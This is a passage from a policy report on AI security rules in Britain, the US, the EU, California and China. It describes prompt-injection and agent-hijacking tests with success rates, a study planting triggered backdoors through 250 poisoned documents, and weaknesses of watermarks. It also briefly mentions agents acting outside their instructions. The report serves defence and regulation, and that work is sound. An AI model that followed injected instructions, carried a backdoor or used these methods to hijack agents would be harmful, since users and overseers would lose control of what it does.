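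The measure closest to completion was the use of AI in the government's own defences. Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), reported that two pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government will now extend the programme. Narayan did not break the total down by severity, so it is hard to judge how much safer the departments became. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, adds that the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This figure may be more informative, since attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it.

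The other measures were plans. The NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working out how the government should respond when an AI agent causes serious harm. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), these plans are separate because an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

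Ministers also said they would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it, so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an agent that tries to enter another company's network and fails only because a password has changed. Without a duty to report it, the company might tell no one because no harm was done, and other companies using the same agent could not learn from it.

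Narayan also confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. The institute regained access after the British government negotiated with the developers and Washington, which suggests that access is fragile when it depends on goodwill.

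### The Bill since October

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It updates Britain's 2018 rules on the security of essential services. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the Bill extends those rules to data centres above certain thresholds and applies to companies serving Britain wherever they are established. The firm considers the Bill narrower than NIS2, the equivalent EU law, and less prescriptive about security measures. The Bill reached the House of Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

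On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry will follow. The Bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on 24 November.

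The amendment appears to go well beyond reporting. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company could come under the law as a critical supplier. Smith objects that the government added these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models whose makers might delay releases there, citing research that developers already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States. That figure predates the new powers, so it does not measure their effect. The Bill already reached foreign companies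 before the amendment, but the complaint about scrutiny is strong because so much depends on rules that ministers have yet to write.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. Baker also pointed out that companies had often reported agent incidents months after they happened. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so Baker wants mandatory reporting paired with monitoring of agents as they run. Palo Alto Networks would benefit from more spending on security, but the argument for monitoring is still sound.

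Other critics doubt that the Bill as a whole is strong enough. On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee concluded that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee wants regulation to cover more organisations and wants regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. The committee's criticism concerned cyberattacks and other threats from hostile states, not just AI. In a survey covered the next day in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026), MPs also warned that Britain was unprepared for future threats.

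Some want a power to switch AI systems off. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed in the Commons by the Labour MP, would allow regulations to give ministers last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Okta, which sells login software, asked for one in the Bill after Narayan's speech. Such a power could stop an agent running in a British data centre but would be much less use against one running abroad.

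## NIST's guidance on attacks against AI systems

The closest American counterpart to EN 304 223 is a set of documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and cannot issue fines. A taxonomy names and sorts the attacks, a profile lists the security outcomes an organisation should aim for, and a series of control overlays will describe specific measures. Only the taxonomy is final, and NIST is already revising it.

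An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST therefore renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but left its earlier publications unchanged. NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Only the term has changed in these documents, so the "SI systems" in NIST's recent drafts include ordinary chatbots and CV screeners.

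### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack happens. The table applies the four attacker goals to an AI assistant that reads an employee's email and can send replies.

| Attacker's goal | Example |
|---|---|
| Availability breakdown: stop the system from working properly | An email contains text that sends the assistant into a long, useless task |
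| Integrity violation: make the system produce wrong results | Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant report the wrong bank account |
| Privacy compromise: obtain confidential information | An email tells the assistant to forward the employee's files |
| Misuse enablement: get past the developer's restrictions | The employee jailbreaks the assistant to write a phishing message |

The first three goals apply to any machine-learning system, while the fourth mainly concerns generative AI. Prompt injection appears in three of the four rows because one technique can serve several goals. A defence that blocks one goal may not stop the attacker from achieving another. For example, if the employer stops the assistant from sending files to strangers, the secrets are safer, but the assistant can still report the wrong bank account.

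An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Anyone can be a white-box attacker against a model with public weights. Attackers also differ in what they can access or control. One may control some of the training data, another a web page that the model will read, and a third may have only an ordinary user account. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and prompt injection happen after deployment.

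Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that known defences have limits. Developers can defend against evasion with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. They can also use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This can guarantee that the answer will not change, but only for alterations below a certain size. Formal verification can prove a similar property mathematically, though it is hard to apply to large models. All of these methods reduce accuracy, require more computing time, or both. For many tasks, no learning algorithm has been proven secure, so designing defences remains a process of trial and error.

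On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition (SP 2400-102), open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents and adds a separate index of these attacks. Agents warrant this focus because a successful attack can make them take actions, such as sending money, whereas a hijacked chatbot can only give a bad answer.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

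The second layer builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that many organisations already use to plan their security. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to AI in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, Defend covers using AI in its cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI.

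*Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) illustrates the method with a row on login credentials. The framework's general outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. Under Secure, NIST advises in sample text that an AI system may need its own account so that the organisation can trace what the system did. Under Defend, NIST suggests using AI to flag unusual logins and giving each defensive agent a traceable identity. Under Thwart, standard practice applies but matters more because AI makes stealing credentials easier.

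Thwart therefore covers how potential victims can defend themselves against AI misuse. A bank following the profile would prepare for AI-written phishing emails, but the profile does not include steps for the model's developer to prevent the model from writing them.

Commenters on the draft wanted clearer priorities. NIST responded in April 2026 with four options, from keeping the existing three levels to dropping priorities. One option would rate each item by how much AI changes the work, rather than by how soon an organisation should do it. Under that option, the advice to give AI systems their own credentials would go from priority 1 to "minimal", because organisations already manage credentials. A security manager could easily misread "minimal" to mean that the work can be left until last.

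The profile is far from final. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026. Its *Cyber SI Profile* page, however, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the concerns that participants raised in January. The concern is reasonable, since the draft predates much of the recent progress in agents.

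NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions, and refers to the same framework throughout. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it does not cover hijacked agents.

### Adapting an ordinary control to AI

The third layer starts from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A control is a measure such as restricting access or keeping logs. An overlay adapts a selection of controls to a particular use. NIST plans an introductory volume, IR 8605, and four overlays, one each for predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents.

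The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline on predictive AI that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers systems that forecast or classify, and one of its two example uses is software that scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. The outline assumes the organisation already has a standard set of security controls for moderate-impact systems, so it explains only what AI changes.

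The control AC-06, on least privilege, is a good example. In the general catalogue, it requires an organisation to give users, and the programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. The outline leaves that requirement as it is and adds guidance on applying it to AI:

- The organisation identifies the minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people.
- It considers giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring agents separate identities that they do not share.
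- It restricts each service account to specific data sets, model files and computing resources.
- It expects the necessary permissions to change over the system's life.

For the CV screener, this could mean letting the training pipeline read past hiring records and save a new model, while letting the scoring service read the finished model and the latest applications but write only scores. An attacker who took over the scoring service could then falsify some scores but could not plant records for the next round of training.

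The outline links AC-06 to two attacks in the taxonomy, NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning). The credentials row in the Cyber AI Profile also lists controls from SP 800-53. A security team can therefore start with an attack or a desired outcome and follow the references to a control it can implement.

None of the outline's eleven worked examples changes a control's requirement. Ten only add explanation, and the one on vulnerability scanning also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model. NIST told participants in the April session that the controls for AI would largely resemble those for any software. This makes the overlays easier to adopt, because security staff and auditors already know the control catalogue. The outline also proposes 48 further controls, including one on provenance (SR-04).

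Relying on familiar controls can also lead organisations to repeat known mistakes. The outline's example on detecting unauthorised commands advises organisations to parse incoming data for system commands, much as they look for SQL injection. That may work for a model that reads sensor measurements, but it would do little to protect a CV screener built on a language model, for the reasons David C gives for treating prompt injection differently from SQL injection. The generative overlay will therefore need a different approach.

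NIST had planned to publish drafts of IR 8605 and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest item on the project's page.

### Government tests of agents

CAISI has tried to measure how easily an attacker can hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection. Its first study, from January 2025, used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an agent's work with office tools, travel bookings, Slack messages and bank accounts. In each scenario, the agent is given a legitimate task but encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The hijack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task.

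The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time was among the best models at resisting these attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking scenarios, although the testers had designed them only for the office tasks.

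In a second experiment, CAISI tested whether repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. It used five malicious tasks, including running an untrusted program and sending out a two-factor authentication code, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success each time, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The lower figure suggests that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time and was very vulnerable to others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task, because an average counts sending a harmless email the same as stealing a file.

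That model is now old, but later tests found the same weakness in newer ones. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on US frontier models. The security company Gray Swan then ran a public competition in which participants attacked 13 frontier models, with help from CAISI, its British counterpart and several developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Participants had to hijack the agent without leaving any sign of the attack in its final reply, because a user who sees only that reply would have no reason to intervene.

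Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and was not consistently related to their general ability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was less common. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses could therefore benefit from developing attacks against a robust one.

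CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used HijackEval, a newer private test in which an agent works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks across combinations of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. It chose the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured success on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights.

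CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly devised an attack, tested it and searched for a stronger one tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other models with public weights, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, so it supports only a rough ranking. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, and Z.ai's service may behave differently.

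### What the tests mean for rules on robustness

The tests show that an attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. The same Claude model would have looked fairly secure based on the 11% result alone and very insecure based on the 81% result. GLM-5.2 had a perfect score against public attacks, but that score was no guide to how it would fare against someone who studied it. Research in 2025 found the same problem with defences, several of which had looked strong but failed once attackers adapted to them.

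A rule that requires a system to resist "known attacks" would therefore be easy to check, but a system could easily satisfy it without being very secure. A regulator could make Article 15 or EN 304 223 more demanding by requiring testers to adapt their attacks to the system, make repeated attempts and record how much effort they spent. Repeated attempts matter because an attack, such as a malicious email or a fake road sign, only has to succeed once.

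The number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of effort. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a larger collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Fixed tests are still useful because two laboratories can run the same 31 attacks and compare results. The outcome of an adaptive test depends on the testers' skill, which makes it awkward to use in a law backed by fines. A company could also run the fixed set cheaply after each update. It makes sense to treat a fixed test as a minimum that every system must pass, then use adaptive testing to judge the systems that could do serious harm.

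Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Even a hard assessment fits poorly with that approach if it is done only once, before sale.

Rules could instead address how developers build the system around the model. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request before it sees any outside text, and conventional code then controls what the agent may do with the data it collects. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded on one benchmark against a version for teams of agents. On another benchmark, that version completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than one that protected each agent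 separately.

This result is promising because the protection does not depend on the model detecting every attack. The design can stop an email from triggering a payment the user never asked for, but it cannot verify a bank account number in that email. The strongest case is therefore for robustness rules that require strict limits on what an agent can do, and hijacking tests to check whether those limits hold.

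### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST's guidance can become compulsory when laws or contracts require it. Federal law requires agencies to follow certain NIST standards, including FIPS 200, under which they must choose their security controls from SP 800-53. Companies that sell cloud services to the government have long had to meet a selection of the same controls through an approval programme called FedRAMP. The Defense Department writes a related NIST publication, SP 800-171, into many of its contracts. The AI overlays could become compulsory in the same ways, and an agency could require them in a contract without waiting for Congress. Private customers can also require them by contract, as they can with EN 304 223.

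Customers may also sue a company for negligence if it loses their data, and argue that a reasonable company would have followed NIST's guidance. A court does not have to agree, but both sides can use the guidance as a benchmark. Some states go further, such as Ohio, where a 2018 law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes conform to a recognised framework, including NIST's. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell, predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The profile is still a preliminary draft, however, so a plaintiff who relied on it today would have a weak case.

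The main objection to this approach is that organisations choose their own level of protection. NIST has said they may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them. The outline's guidance on quality metrics has the same weakness. Under it, organisations should deploy a model only if it meets the metrics, but each organisation defines its own. The maker of a CV screener could allow up to 40% of hidden instructions to succeed, measure 35% and report that the screener had passed.

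Like EN 304 223, the guidance leaves values open, which suits a document that covers very different systems. This causes fewer problems in procurement, where the agency buying the system can set the values and refuse a product that doesn't meet them, than in voluntary use, where the company sets its own.

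## Rules on the origin of training data and AI-made content

An attacker can compromise a model before anyone deploys it by planting documents in its training data. In October 2025, a team from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, reported that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison, since 0.1% of a trillion-token training set is a billion tokens.

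### How 250 documents can poison a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. In the main experiment, a compromised model responded to the trigger with gibberish and otherwise behaved normally. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

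The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text at random points. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, making 72 models.

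The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack was about equally effective on both.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses far fewer examples. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. An attacker who planted this kind of backdoor could use the trigger to bypass the model's refusals. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public service.

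However, the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a commercial model. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training run would survive the safety training that developers do afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Earlier research on how long backdoors last is inconclusive. The largest model in the study was also small by 2026 standards, and a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent leak files in certain situations, might require more documents.

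The results still give developers good reason not to rely on the size of a training set for protection. A larger set usually draws on more sources, so an attacker has more places to plant the same 250 documents. To help anyone find so few documents, rules on provenance would also have to require very detailed records of training data.

### What developers have to record

Four measures adopted since 2024 address the origin of training data, but only one, a set of voluntary guidelines, was written mainly for security.

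In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published these guidelines as *AI Data Security* (2025), together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidelines cover three risks: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and data drift (gradual changes in the data a system receives). They set out ten steps, starting with checking that sources are trustworthy. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) adds that organisations should track provenance and use digital signatures to verify changes to their data.

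A digital signature is stronger than a cryptographic hash alone. An attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash can make the two match, but can't sign the new file without the publisher's private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

The second measure is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems from the same dates as Article 15. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to manage where their data comes from and how it is collected, cleaned and labelled, as well as the assumptions behind it, possible biases and any gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The article mainly addresses systems that work badly or discriminate because of poor data. It does not mention attackers,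 but Article 15 covers data poisoning.

The third measure, under Article 53 of the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary follows a Commission template and is meant largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It covers public and licensed data sets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data produced by another AI model). Providers also describe how they respect copyright holders' requests to opt out.

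California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about their training data online. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" addressing twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the topics include the data's sources, when it was collected, whether collection is continuing and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also describe how they cleaned or modified the data.

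| Measure | Who can see the record | How detailed it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 security guidelines | The organisation and anyone it chooses to show | Potentially every file and every change to it |
| Article 10 | National authorities, through the technical documentation | A description of each data set; authorities can also demand access to the data |
| EU template | The public | Names of large public data sets and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies |
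| AB 2013 | The public | A general description, with the number of data points given as a range if the developer prefers |

### Whether a disclosure would reveal poisoned data

An attacker could buy the expired domain of a small gardening site, post 250 poisoned documents there and wait for an AI developer to collect them. The developer's AB 2013 disclosure might state that its training data includes public web pages collected between 2023 and 2026, which would be accurate whether or not the pages were poisoned.

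The EU template requires more detail, but the gardening site would probably contribute too little text to be among the top 10% of domains. Even if it appeared, readers would see only its name. The template's size categories are also broad, and the lowest for text covers anything below one billion tokens. The 250 documents in the poisoning study contained about 420,000 tokens, so they would not visibly change the reported size.

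Under Article 10, an authority could do more because it can demand the data itself, but it would struggle to find the poison by reading a sample. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the training set would contain 260 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. An automated search for gibberish would do much better against this poison, but it would miss false medical claims in fluent English.

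An authority would also have trouble if the poison were in a model that the provider bought or downloaded. The company in the earlier example, which builds a CV screener on an open language model, could document its own hiring records thoroughly, but it usually could not trace the web pages that someone else used to train the model.

Only the security guidelines, out of the four measures, could stop the attack before training, and only in some cases. The replacement pages would fail the check if the data set's publisher had signed the gardening pages before the domain changed hands. But if the publisher first collected the pages after the attacker had poisoned them, it would sign the poisoned versions and they would pass.

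EN 304 223 recommends recording page addresses and download dates, which would help a developer trace the 250 documents once someone has discovered the attack. The two public disclosure rules do not require developers to publish such precise details.

The public summaries have a more modest security benefit. If researchers found that a well-known public data set had been poisoned, customers could check whether a model's EU summary listed it and, if so, ask the developer what it had done in response.

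A rule written for security would have to require a private record of each item's source, collection date and hash that authorities or independent auditors could inspect. It would also have to require tests of the finished model, since some poisoned data will get past any check. AB 2013 and the EU template do not need these measures for their own purposes, such as helping authors find out whether a company trained on a collection of pirated books.

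### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, it made three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes private property, and is too vague. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that training data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public."

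The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law, disputes that argument. Its page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. CAIDP also points out that several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were already working to comply. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions about using them.

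xAI has a reasonable point about very detailed disclosures. Even if every document in a training set is public, a company may have spent a great deal of money working out which documents to choose and in what proportions. A competitor could learn much from an exact list. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, however, and "we used public web pages and licensed books" would not tell a competitor much. The trade-secret objection is therefore much stronger against a full public inventory than against the law California actually passed.

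Attackers could also use a full inventory to identify which domains to watch and buy when they expire. This is a good reason to keep the most detailed records from the public, but not from regulators and auditors.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. The preliminary decision did not settle whether the law is valid.

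xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and argued that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting disclosure on 22 July. So did a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CAIDP expected the court to rule later in 2026. Developers have to comply with AB 2013 unless a court blocks it.

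### How marks on AI output work

Other provenance rules cover content that AI systems produce. They are mainly meant to help people recognise fake photographs and recordings, and they rely on two kinds of mark.

The first is signed metadata, a note inside a file that records how the file was made. An image generator writes the note, computes a hash of the picture and signs both. A viewer's software can then check the signature and detect any change to the picture or the note. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers the C2PA standard the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements for signed metadata.

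A screenshot copies a picture without its metadata, and copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can also remove the metadata, as Mondaq explains. The signature lets people detect forged metadata, but it cannot stop anyone from deleting metadata.

The second kind of mark, a watermark, is part of the content itself. To watermark an image, the generator changes its pixels in small ways that a detector can find but people cannot see. The changes are designed to survive ordinary processing such as compression and resizing.

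Watermarking text is harder because text has no pixels that can be changed unnoticed. In one well-known method, the generator uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", at every step. It then chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green. If 140 out of 200 are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 100 million.

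The method needs a reasonably long text. If 14 out of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is the same, but ordinary text would reach it about 6% of the time. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites the 200-token text and the number of green tokens falls to 120, the probability that ordinary text would have that many rises to about 0.3%. A detector that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million human-written texts of that length.

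Using both metadata and a watermark gives some protection if one is lost. TechInformed describes a C2PA design in which a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the content, can be used to find a copy of the metadata stored elsewhere. Someone who finds a screenshot without its metadata could then recover it, provided the watermark or fingerprint still worked.

Neither mark helps if the generator does not apply it. Someone running a model with public weights may be able to switch off the watermarking code, and a fraudster can choose a tool that never had any. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that a picture is real. A valid mark is more informative, although an attacker may be able to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to pass it off as fake.

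### The marking rules in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the article does not specify how often they must survive editing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists several exceptions, including source code and standard editing. China also requires labels on AI-made content.

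Article 50 separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes visibly or audibly, no later than when a person first encounters them, so a hidden watermark is not enough. Deployers must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it or it is under editorial control. Like the ban on nudification apps, these rules do not apply to people who use AI privately, but the provider must still mark the file.

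The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. Providers that sign it must mark most content shared online with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The law firm Slaughter and May says this is because no single technique is currently sufficient for compliance. Text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there. Text under 200 tokens needs no mark, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

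The code also requires providers to offer a free detection tool that shows which kind of mark it found. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that providers can temporarily restrict text detection to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because text detection is less reliable. Companies that do not sign the code can comply in other ways, but the Commission warns that authorities may ask them for more information. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

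California's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. It became operative in August 2026, and legislators rewrote much of it within weeks through SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new law removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so small providers must now comply too. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

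Providers must still add a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, records when the system created or altered the content, and includes a unique identifier. The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires this disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Ordinary metadata would not meet that standard, so providers will probably need watermarks as well. But the whole duty applies only where technically feasible, so they have a defence if no available watermark is strong enough.

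Providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether their own system created or altered a file. A person who finds a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools, because a negative result from one doesn't rule out the other companies' systems. To address this, the EU code requires a way for different detection tools to work together by February 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply |
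|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 in the EU; California's AI Transparency Act |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000's changes to the California act |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large online platforms and sites that host generative AI models |
| 2 February 2027 | The EU code's deadline for making detection tools work together |
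| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices |

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year of noncompliance could therefore cost about $1.8 million, which is a serious sum for a small company but a minor expense for a large one.

The duties for online platforms may matter more, because much metadata disappears when people upload files. From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to show users the provenance information they detect and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly remove it. Hosting sites must not knowingly offer generative AI systems that fail to add the required disclosures. This should make unmarked generators harder to find, but it cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded.

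## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figures. The Chinese tests mostly measure whether a model produces forbidden content rather than how well it resists an attacker. The pass marks come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard that China's market regulator, SAMR, issued with the national standards body in 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

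### How a service reaches the public

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that uses a model only internally. The provider of a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator.

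The provider tests the service itself or hires an outside assessor. The provider then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with material such as its test questions and blocked keywords. Officials can put their own questions to the model before the application goes to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model another provider has already filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

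Authorities can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the CAC's Shanghai office took special enforcement action in the generative AI sector in late 2025.

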